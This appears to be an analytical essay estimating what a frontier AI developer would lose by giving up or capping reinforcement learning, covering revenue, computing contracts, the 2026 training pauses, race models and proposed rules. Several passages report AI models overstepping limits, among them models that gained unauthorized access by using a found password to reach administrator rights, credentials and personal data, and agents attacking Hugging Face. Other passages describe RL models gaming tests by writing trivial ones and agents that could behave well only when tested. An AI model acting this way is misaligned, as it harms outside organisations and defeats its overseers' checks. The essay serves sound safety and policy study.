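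A developer that added only preference training to imitation could still offer a chatbot. GPT-4o is a rough guide to what its model could do, although OpenAI has kept GPT-4o's full training recipe secret. GPT-4o scored within 3 points of o1 on general knowledge but 65 points below it on the AIME mathematics exam. The developer could compete in conversation, drafting and brainstorming, but would lose customers who need difficult mathematics, scientific analysis or coding agents.

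That comparison is from 2024. The gap in reasoning is probably larger now, because developers have since multiplied their spending on RL, although better base models may have closed some of it. Customers have also shifted towards reasoning models. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. According to XAGI Labs' *OpenRouter's State of AI*, a summary of the study, reasoning models' share of tokens rose from zero to over half, and programming dominated spending. Token counts exaggerate the shift, though, because reasoning models use more tokens per request. If they use three times as many as other models, half of the tokens is only a quarter of the requests.

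With distillation, a developer could keep most of its chat and mathematics products and offer a decent coding assistant. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled copy of R1 scored within 9 points of the original on LiveCodeBench. The most expensive agents would be harder to match. If the developer could copy only open models, it would start about four months behind, and its own training would add to the delay. It would also forgo gains like the 15 points that a short round of RL added to Phi-4-reasoning on AIME 2025.

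A developer would lose the least by capping its RL. Cursor's twentyfold increase in RL for Composer 1.5 raised its scores by 6 to 9 points, so a cap at the earlier level would have left them about that much lower. Ord estimates that a developer that used a tenth as much RL as its rivals would need about three times as many tokens per answer to match them.

A developer that capped the length of its training tasks could still compete for work longer than the cap. An agent trained only on tasks of up to 50 steps, with 99.5% reliability per step, would finish 138-step tasks half the time if that reliability held on longer work. It probably wouldn't hold completely, because long tasks require skills that short ones don't exercise, such as summarising earlier work. The developer could sell agents for everyday bug fixes, but would be at a disadvantage in selling agents that work unattended for a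 day.

### What a lead is worth

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". It also disclosed that more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to an AFP report in TechCentral.ie.

The 80% figure shows that customers upgrade, but not that a developer would lose 80% of its revenue within six months if its models stopped improving. If a company's customers all paid the same amount every month and always switched to its newest model, all of its revenue would come from new models, even if no customer would have left without them.

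Customers upgrade quickly within a model family. Vercel (2026), whose platform passes developers' requests to many companies' models, found that one model released in mid-June accounted for 76% of the tokens used across its model family that month. This figure doesn't measure how many customers leave when a rival has something better, which we need to know to estimate what a developer would lose.

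Google provided a test on 18 November when it launched Gemini 4 Neon, a model for programming and agents, at a price 25% below that of Claude Opus 5.5. Zonebourse's *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026) reports that a month earlier Google had received only about a quarter of what OpenRouter users spent on Google and Anthropic models combined. On Sunday 29 November it received 51.5%, according to 中财网's *Gemini模型表现突出 谷歌AI支出反超Anthropic* (2026). OpenRouter's head of insights attributed the gain more to Gemini's performance on complex coding than to its price.

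If the combined spending had stayed the same, Anthropic's revenue on OpenRouter would have fallen by about a third in a month. This is close to a worst case, because OpenRouter's customers can change models easily, and 29 November was a single day. Large companies may switch more slowly. Zonebourse also cites an estimate by the investor Menlo Ventures that Anthropic receives 55% of large companies' spending on model APIs and Google 9%.

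Customers are free to leave, however. Anthropic charges mostly by use, and Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) point out in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* that many customers can cut their spending at any time. Five customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

A developer that falls behind can keep some customers by charging less, but prices for older abilities fall fast. TechCentral.ie cites an estimate by the research company Morningstar that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell from \$17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, which means it halved about every four months. At that rate, a developer four months behind would be selling abilities whose market price had nearly halved since the leaders first offered them. A developer that needed three times as many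 tokens per answer because of a cap on RL would have costs about seven months behind the market.

The prices of open models show what a follower can charge. Open models processed more than half of the text on Vercel's platform in August, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. That left at most about 35% for open models, so customers paid at most about 54% as much per unit of text for them as for closed models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fits that figure, at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

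### An estimate for a company the size of Anthropic

Let $R$ be a developer's yearly revenue and $a$ the share that comes from agents and difficult reasoning. If the developer keeps a fraction $k_a$ of that revenue and $k_o$ of the rest, it loses

$$R\,\big[1-a\,k_a-(1-a)\,k_o\big].$$

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was \$16.96 billion, so $R$ is about \$68 billion a year. Claude Code made up 18% of the run rate in February, but that figure excludes other companies' coding tools and all other difficult work, so a plausible guess for $a$ is 60%. The last column of the table shows the loss if the true share is between 40% and 80%.

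| Version | Agent and reasoning revenue kept | Other revenue kept | Yearly loss if $a$ is 60% | If $a$ is 40–80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict imitation | 5% | 40% | \$55 billion | \$50–60 billion |
| Preference training only | 5% | 60% | \$50 billion | \$42–57 billion |
| Distillation | 40% | 80% | \$30 billion | \$24–35 billion |
| Capped RL | 70% | 90% | \$15 billion | \$12–18 billion |

The 40% for distillation is based on the assumption that the developer keeps 80% of its agents' usage and charges half as much, as sellers of open models seem to do. The other fractions are guesses guided by the benchmarks, and they affect the estimated losses more than the value of $a$ does. If a capped developer kept 90% of its agent revenue instead of 70%, its loss would fall from \$15 billion to about \$7 billion. The ranking of the four versions is therefore more reliable than the dollar amounts.

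Most of the lost revenue would also be lost profit. Anthropic spent \$8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least \$5.93 billion of that went to things other than serving customers, so serving them cost at most about \$3 billion, or 19% of revenue. Each dollar of lost sales would therefore save Anthropic at most about 19 cents, and it would save nothing if Anthropic lost that dollar by cutting its price to keep a customer.

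If a third of that \$5.93 billion went to RL, giving up RL would save the developer about \$4 billion a year, plus whatever it pays for training tasks. That would offset a good part of the loss under a strict cap, but little of the loss under strict imitation. Anthropic would probably spend the savings on pretraining, though.

The estimate is based on the market as it was in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue grew by 47%. A developer that gave up RL would also lose some of its future growth, which the estimate doesn't include.

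### Computing bills

Giving up RL is much more expensive for a company that has already signed contracts on the assumption of rapid growth. By 30 September 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about \$895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, according to the revised prospectus (Financial Express, 2026). Other counts are lower because they treat conditional contracts differently. AFP counted at least \$417 billion in commitments made since late 2025 to rent chips and servers, and said cancellable and planned contracts could nearly double that total.

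Some of the contracts are flexible. Muppidi and Hirsch report that, starting in 2027, Anthropic can end its lease with SpaceX with 90 days' notice, but a \$110 billion deal with Amazon lasts until 2036.

If Anthropic paid the \$895 billion evenly over ten years, it would owe about \$90 billion a year. That is five times its annualized computing spending in the first half of 2026 and more than its annualized revenue in the third quarter. So Anthropic needs a lot of growth even if it doesn't limit how it trains its models. If it limited itself to distillation and its revenue stayed at \$38 billion, it would be short by about \$52 billion a year before paying any salaries.

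Anthropic had about \$132 billion in cash and similar investments at the end of June, and its stock market listing in November raised \$81 billion. Together, these sums would cover the shortfall for about four years. It could also rent out computing capacity it no longer needed, but the most likely customers would be rivals that wanted it for RL. A developer that made the same promise before signing such contracts would have far less to lose.

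### The delays of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their work in 2026, which makes for a partial test of what restraint costs.

| Company | When | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February to June | Release of its Mythos model |
| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced 18 August | RL on its latest models meant for release; its largest planned RL run also stayed on hold |
| Anthropic | Several weeks, announced 31 August | Training in its riskier RL environments |
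| OpenAI | Late September | Training of its latest models, and the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Anthropic | November to January, at least six weeks | Pretraining of its next model |

Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model is the clearest case of a company giving up a lead. In October, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, as quoted by Tech Trenches, a software blog critical of the company. But Anthropic withheld Mythos for most of the second quarter, and its revenue still grew by about 144% that quarter. A company can evidently withhold its best model and still grow very quickly if the models it does sell are good enough.

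OpenAI's August pause is closer to the subject because it stopped RL itself. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reports that OpenAI was responding to its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to early signs that its upcoming Astra model had dangerous hacking abilities. The company used the two-week pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. The Associated Press reported a second pause in September. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI isn't publicly traded, so it has no share price to show how investors reacted. Its growth reportedly sped up after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, so the August pause doesn't seem to have done lasting commercial damage.

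Anthropic said in its October prospectus that pauses like its pretraining delay could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Amodei announced the delay more prominently in an essay on 30 November. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

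A rough upper estimate is possible. Suppose that new models cause all of Anthropic's growth, that growth continues at 47% a quarter, and that the whole schedule slips by six weeks. Revenue would then be lower than planned by

$$1-1.47^{-6/13}\approx 16\%,$$

or about \$2.8 billion in a quarter the size of the third. The real cost is probably much smaller, since Anthropic went on releasing other models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

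Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay and closed at \$106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is poor evidence that investors reward restraint, because Anthropic had disclosed the delay five weeks earlier. Tech Trenches also points out that the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy them.

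### Why giving up a method would cost more than a pause

After a pause, a developer resumes at its old speed and stays behind by roughly the length of the pause. A developer that gives up a method keeps falling further behind. If RL supplies a fraction $f$ of the industry's progress, then a developer without it is behind after $t$ months by

$$f\,t \text{ months},$$

in addition to whatever it lost at the start by removing the RL it already used. With $f=0.3$, it loses as much ground as a six-week pause in five months. After 13 months, it is four months behind, about as far as the best open models are now. After two years, it is seven months behind. Nobody knows the true value of $f$, and it could shrink if pretraining improves faster than RL.

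A company can also keep selling its existing products during a pause, and customers who expect a better model within a few months have little reason to leave. They might not wait if the company had ruled out the method that made its agents reliable.

OpenAI and Anthropic, both leading companies, also held back some RL in August, so neither lost as much ground to the other as it would have by pausing alone. A developer that gave up RL while its competitors continued would not have that protection.

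Anthropic's pretraining delay is an especially weak test because pretraining is the imitation stage. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would use the time and computing power to train them further. If so, Anthropic could be doing more RL during the delay.

A delay also sets a developer back further than it used to. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent almost three months inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a three-month delay would have in 2025. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, so the equivalent 2025 delay could be from about two months to four and a half.

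### Staff, investors and influence

Researchers who specialise in RL would have less to do at a mostly imitative developer, and rivals would be glad to hire them. Other researchers might prefer to work at the imitative developer. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that some of its senior leaders and many employees had signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of AI development. But signing a letter that asks every company to slow down is easier than staying at a company that has slowed down alone, whose shares would probably be worth less.

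Shareholders could object but might not be able to stop the promise. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Its seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board.

Investors can still demand a lower price for shares. Reuters reported that some had cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly \$2 trillion to \$1.5 trillion in a week after the company disclosed financial details, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). AFP linked the lower expectations to slower growth in the third quarter. Mowshowitz saw prediction markets fall only about 4% on that news, which he thought traders had largely expected. A company that needed to raise money only once could afford even the larger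 fall. To raise \$81 billion, it would have to sell about 4% of its shares at a \$2 trillion valuation and 5.4% at \$1.5 trillion. At \$500 billion it would have to sell about 16%, and a company with Anthropic's computing bills may have to raise money again.

Lost influence is harder to estimate. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post illustrated the reasoning with numbers. If a careful company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well when it leads and a 60% chance when a rival leads, it would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. This reasoning holds only if the company is right about itself, and every company has a motive to think it is the careful one. Fudan University describes a report that similarly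 concludes that a lone pause would leave one laboratory behind without making the industry safer.

The lost business would also strengthen the developers that kept using RL. Vercel found that four American laboratories received 95% of the spending on its platform in June, so most customers who left one of them would probably go to another.

A company that holds to a principle can also lose favour with its government. In February 2026 the US defence secretary declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop its ban on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A federal appeals court upheld the decision two to one in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to review it. Government contracts bring in less than 2% of Anthropic's revenue, but Financial Express reports that it also fears losing commercial customers and partners. The dispute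 was about how customers may use Claude, so it is only a loose guide to how a government would treat a company that limited its training methods.

### What restraint might earn

A mostly imitative developer might have fewer serious accidents. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during tests involving roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Hindustan Times describes a model that kept working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to get administrator access. It then collected more credentials and opened someone's personal data. A model that couldn't work productively for ten hours would be less likely to get that far. But training wasn't the only cause, since a testing partner had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet.

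Fewer accidents would mean fewer investigations and fewer interrupted training runs, but so far there is little sign that they would mean more sales. On 30 July, Anthropic first disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations, and its revenue still grew by 47% that quarter. OpenAI's agents passed 20 million weekly users in August, a month after the attack on Hugging Face. Customers may care more after an accident that harms them directly.

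Banks, hospitals and public agencies are the most likely buyers of a model that sticks to familiar methods, because they have to explain their decisions to regulators, but they would have to value that quality highly. To make up a loss of \$15 billion a year, Anthropic would need 1,500 new customers paying \$10 million each, which is six times the number of customers that size it has now. A smaller developer with no large computing contracts might need only a few dozen such customers to survive, though it would have much less influence over how other developers train their models.

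## Could such a commitment be believed, kept or made binding on all?

A company the size of Anthropic might lose \$15 billion a year if it alone capped its RL. If every rival accepted the same cap, it would avoid most of that loss, because customers would have no better alternative. Each developer therefore has reason to want a general limit, but not to be the only one that keeps to it.

### Trading safety for speed

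*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this incentive mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c-s$ finishes first, so safety slows a team down. The winner's system works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. A working system is worth 1 to the winner and $1-e$ to each of the other teams, where $e$ measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

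Suppose none of the $n$ teams knows how capable it or any other team is. They all choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of a rival is worth $s\,e$ to it. But in the races it would have won anyway, it has made disaster more likely by $\varepsilon$. The gain and the loss balance when

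$$\frac{s\,e}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{\mu}{e\,n}.$$

If that fraction is above 1, the teams choose full safety.

With two teams, $\mu=1$ and $e=1$, both choose $s=0.5$, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose full safety, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would be 0.5. The risk of disaster rises to 80% with five teams, and falls to zero with two teams that mind losing half as much.

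Better information can make the race more dangerous. If each of the two teams in the first example knows its own capability, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, whether or not it also knows the other's. But when everyone's capability is public, the leader takes more care the further ahead it is.

To apply the model here, we must assume that outcome-based RL makes a developer faster and its language models riskier. The model also has a single finishing line, whereas real developers release new language models every few months, and nobody can measure $\mu$ or $e$. The model explains why teams that would all prefer caution may abandon it, but its percentages are not forecasts.

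### When restraint pays

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) studied the same problem as a choice between cooperating and defecting. Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to limit their RL. The table gives the value of each outcome to A, in invented units that combine profit with the risk of an accident. B's payoffs mirror A's.

| | B limits RL | B does not |
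|---|---|---|
| A limits RL | 10 | 2 |
| A does not | 8 | 5 |

If A thinks B will limit its RL with probability $p$, A does better to limit its own when

$$10p+2(1-p)>8p+5(1-p),$$

which means $p>0.6$. So A should hold back only if it is more than 60% sure of B. If the 8 were a 12, because A could take most of B's customers, A would gain by using RL whatever B did. In a single round, no amount of trust would change that.

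According to Askell and colleagues, companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other more, gain more when all of them hold back, or lose more when none of them do. It also helps if a company loses less by holding back alone, or gains less by exploiting a rival that does.

The case for acting alone depends mostly on the 2 in the table, which is A's payoff if it limits its RL and B does not. If that payoff were 4, A would need to be only 33% sure that B would limit its RL too, and if it were 6, A would limit its RL whatever B did. A lead can raise the payoff for a while. If RL supplies 30% of the industry's progress, a developer that is six months ahead can forgo further gains from RL for 20 months before a rival catches up. Customers who value familiar methods would also raise the payoff, and public funding can make it almost independent of what rivals do, as it did for Apertus.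 Askell and colleagues add that companies entering a market late often do better than the first. If so, speed is worth less than it seems. But a company with computing contracts like Anthropic's has little room to hold back alone.

Developers also face this choice with every new model. If one breaks an agreement and the others notice, they can drop their own restraint, which makes the gain from cheating short-lived.

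### What an inspector would check

Computing records are the easiest place to start, because an inspector can compare them with the number of processors a developer owns or rents. They would reveal a run on the scale of Grok 4's, but might not reveal a small one. Ai2's RL run on a 70-billion-parameter model used about 0.05% as much processor time as the pretraining of Apertus, so an inspector who accounted for 99% of the Apertus budget could still miss twenty runs of that size. Small runs matter, since Microsoft gained 15 points on AIME from RL on about 6,000 problems.

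Training code reveals more, but a developer can split RL into separate programs, using one to sample answers, a second to delete the failures and a third to run supervised fine-tuning on the rest. An inspector who read only the third program would see pure imitation.

So the inspector also needs to know where every reward and every training text came from. The table lists ways a developer could follow the wording of its promise while defeating the purpose.

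| Loophole | What the training code shows | What the promise would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the model's own successes | Ordinary SFT | No selection of the model's own answers by result |
| Buying another model's transcripts | Ordinary SFT | Disclosure by suppliers of who or what wrote them |
| Adding model-written text to pretraining | Ordinary pretraining | A filter, or a cut-off date for web pages |
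| On-policy distillation | A teacher's probabilities and no grader | The same limits on how the teacher learned |

The pretraining loophole is the hardest to close, because no filter will find all the web text generated by RL-trained models. A developer could use only pages from before ChatGPT's release, but its model would then lack information about later events. A workable promise would have to ban the deliberate use of this text but allow for some being included by accident.

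Tests of the finished model can't replace these records, because a model that has only imitated R1 writes long reasoning full of words such as "wait", just as a model trained with RL might.

An inspector would therefore need long-term access to the developer's systems. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, including to its training processes, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his claim that such evaluators could check a company's training practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". Anthropic also plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work, which would help an inspector trace data back through separate jobs. The inspector would still have to confirm that the logs were complete.

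Inspection could do harm if it revealed to rivals how capable each developer's models were, because in the race model that knowledge can make matters worse. An inspector could avoid this by publishing only whether each developer had kept its promise.

### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known case of a developer loosening a promise of restraint. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment.

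Anthropic's main reason was the collective action problem. It argued that if it paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Semafor quoted an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

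Williams and Freund report a second reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a new level triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. A promise about RL would similarly tempt a developer to define RL narrowly.

They object to the change mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have shown that the company took the danger seriously, whereas a report in which it admits high risk but justifies release would attract less attention. They worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

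But Williams and Freund had never thought a pause was very likely. The old policy contained an escape clause, and its second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was firmer. On balance, Williams and Freund prefer a company that is honest about its limits to one that makes a promise it won't keep. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports, although it still largely assesses its own work.

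Anthropic made the change before the situation it feared had arisen. That suggests a promise to avoid RL would be hard to keep, since it would cost money every quarter and not only in an emergency. But Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model in November, though no pledge required it to. In both cases, its written policy was a poor guide to what it did.

Anthropic has also made some commitments that apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has an appendix on them. A conditional promise about RL would be easier for a developer to accept than an unconditional one, but it would depend on inspectors who could examine every leading developer.

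### Building something other than an agent

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, has avoided the commercial problem by relying on donors. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer, launched it in June 2025 with about \$30 million, which is what Anthropic took in roughly every four hours in the third quarter of 2026.

Its aim is what Bengio and colleagues call a Scientist AI. One part would propose explanations of the evidence it receives, and another would use them to answer questions and give each answer a probability. The system would have no goals of its own, and it would treat human writing as evidence about the world rather than as behaviour to imitate. Bengio worries that imitating people also teaches a model to deceive and protect itself.

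A careless ban on RL might rule this out. Take the first section's formula for the best possible model, with $\beta=1$. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability of an explanation $y$ before any evidence, and let the reward be the logarithm of the probability that $y$ gives to the evidence. The formula then gives each explanation a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\,P(\text{evidence}\mid y),$$

which is Bayes' rule. The same objective can train an agent to pass tests or a model to weigh explanations, depending on the reward.

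The 2025 paper that proposed Scientist AI offered arguments and a research programme, but no working system to compare with a coding agent. It suggested an early use as a guardrail, which would estimate how likely an agent's next action was to cause harm and block it if the risk was too high. Somebody else would still have to train the agent, presumably with RL. A user could also turn a good enough Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying it out.

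Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell proposed in *Science* in April 2024 that governments ban long-term planning agents above a certain level of capability. These agents choose actions for their effect on a distant goal, and the authors were especially concerned about those trained by RL over long horizons. Regulators would judge an agent's capability in advance from the resources needed to train it. The authors argued that no test of a sufficiently capable agent can be both safe and informative. A test that gives the agent a real chance to do harm is dangerous, but without that chance the agent may recognise the test and behave well.

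This proposal comes closer than the others in this section to limiting RL as a method. It would probably not restrict RL on short mathematics problems, but it could eventually cover coding agents that work unattended for hours. Regulators would have to set thresholds for horizon length and capability. That would be harder now than in 2024, because companies earn billions of dollars a year from such agents.

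### Keeping RL but changing the reward

A developer that finds giving up RL too great a sacrifice could keep it and limit what it rewards. One option is process supervision, which rewards individual steps. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had a model write 1,860 solutions to each problem in a set of mathematics problems and used a reward model to pick one. The pick was correct 78.2% of the time when the reward model had learned from people's judgements of each step, and 72.4% when it had learned from final answers. That improvement required about 800,000 labels for individual steps. The team used the reward model only to choose between solutions, not to train the solver with RL.

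Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had earlier found that feedback on final answers and feedback on steps led to about the same number of right answers on school mathematics, but feedback on steps improved the reasoning behind those answers. In their best system, 3.4% of right answers came from faulty reasoning, down from 14.0% with the best previous method.

DeepSeek tried process rewards for R1 but gave them up because steps in general reasoning were hard to define and judge, and because a learned judge led to reward hacking. The main drawbacks of process supervision therefore seem to be the labels it needs and the difficulty of applying it outside mathematics, more than any loss of accuracy on mathematics.

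In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind described MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a method meant for tasks with several steps. Ordinary RL credits the action at step $t$ with all the rewards that follow, $r_t+r_{t+1}+r_{t+2}+\dots$. MONA credits it with $r_t+a_t$, where $a_t$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the rest of the task.

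Suppose a model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns a reward if the program passes. Ordinary RL encourages the model to write trivial tests, because they make the later reward easy to get. Under MONA, the reward for writing the tests depends only on the overseer's opinion of them. In a very similar experiment, a model trained with ordinary RL learned this trick, while MONA prevented it without anyone having to detect it.

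The drawback of MONA is that training can't reinforce a plan whose merits the overseer fails to see, and some of those plans will be good. If the overseer instead bases approval on how earlier attempts turned out, training indirectly rewards outcomes again. Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on two-step language tasks and a small grid world, so it is still unknown how much this drawback would affect a coding agent on a task with hundreds of steps.

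An inspector might find such a limit easier to check than a ban, because the developer would run its RL openly and the inspector would mainly have to establish what information went into the reward.

### Restraint by agreement or law

In July 2026, employees of several AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world lacks the tools "to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them, according to Fortune (2026). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, argued that survival depended on a coordinated slowdown, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

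In his first essay, from September, Amodei called for outside evaluators, then common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with other governments, including China's. He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two would now be valuable.

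On 29 September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and the companies can leave it without legal penalty.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for a law that would require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a waiting period before a new frontier model can help to develop its successors. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, reports that the waiting period would last 60 to 90 days. The law would also stop companies from training or deploying more capable systems until they met matching safety standards. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait.

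None of these measures limits RL as a method. The waiting period restricts what a company does with a finished model, not how the company trains it, and the safety standards would apply equally to a model that became more capable through pretraining. The embedded evaluators are the most relevant part, because they could enforce a limit on RL if anyone agreed to one.

An agreement between companies could also raise antitrust problems, because competitors that jointly give up a production method may look like a cartel. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust action may deter even beneficial cooperation. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways to organise a pause after a model shows dangerous abilities. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree in advance to pause, accept the verdict of a shared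 auditor, or be legally required to stop. A legal requirement is the safest option under antitrust law, and it also binds companies that would refuse to sign an agreement. Lawfare quotes a leading company as saying it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too.

Experience in other industries also suggests that a commitment works better with some official backing. Askell and colleagues compare the American chemical industry's voluntary safety programme with the nuclear industry's. Most observers consider the nuclear programme more successful, and the likely reason is that it works with a government regulator that can impose penalties.

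Some critics think Amodei's proposals are far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of self-improving models would reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would then add only 84 days. The proposed legal minimum would add 12 to 18 months, if each wait delayed the next model by its full length. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Amodei's idea that a leading company can draw its rivals towards better practices. He argues that staying in the lead to do this also makes rivals race, which is not worth it while even Anthropic's standards are inadequate. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI altogether, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*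 (2026).

Others object to the regulation itself. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei says nothing about how to keep regulators trustworthy, and that established companies with large legal teams would end up writing the rules. A limit on RL would be especially open to such influence because it would need detailed definitions of rewards, graders and permitted data. Large developers know most about these and could draft rules that suited their own methods.

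Developers in other countries might also carry on. Amodei rejects a complete stop partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he relies on export controls to preserve the American lead. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have fewer new models to copy, but an American limit on RL would not stop them from doing RL themselves.
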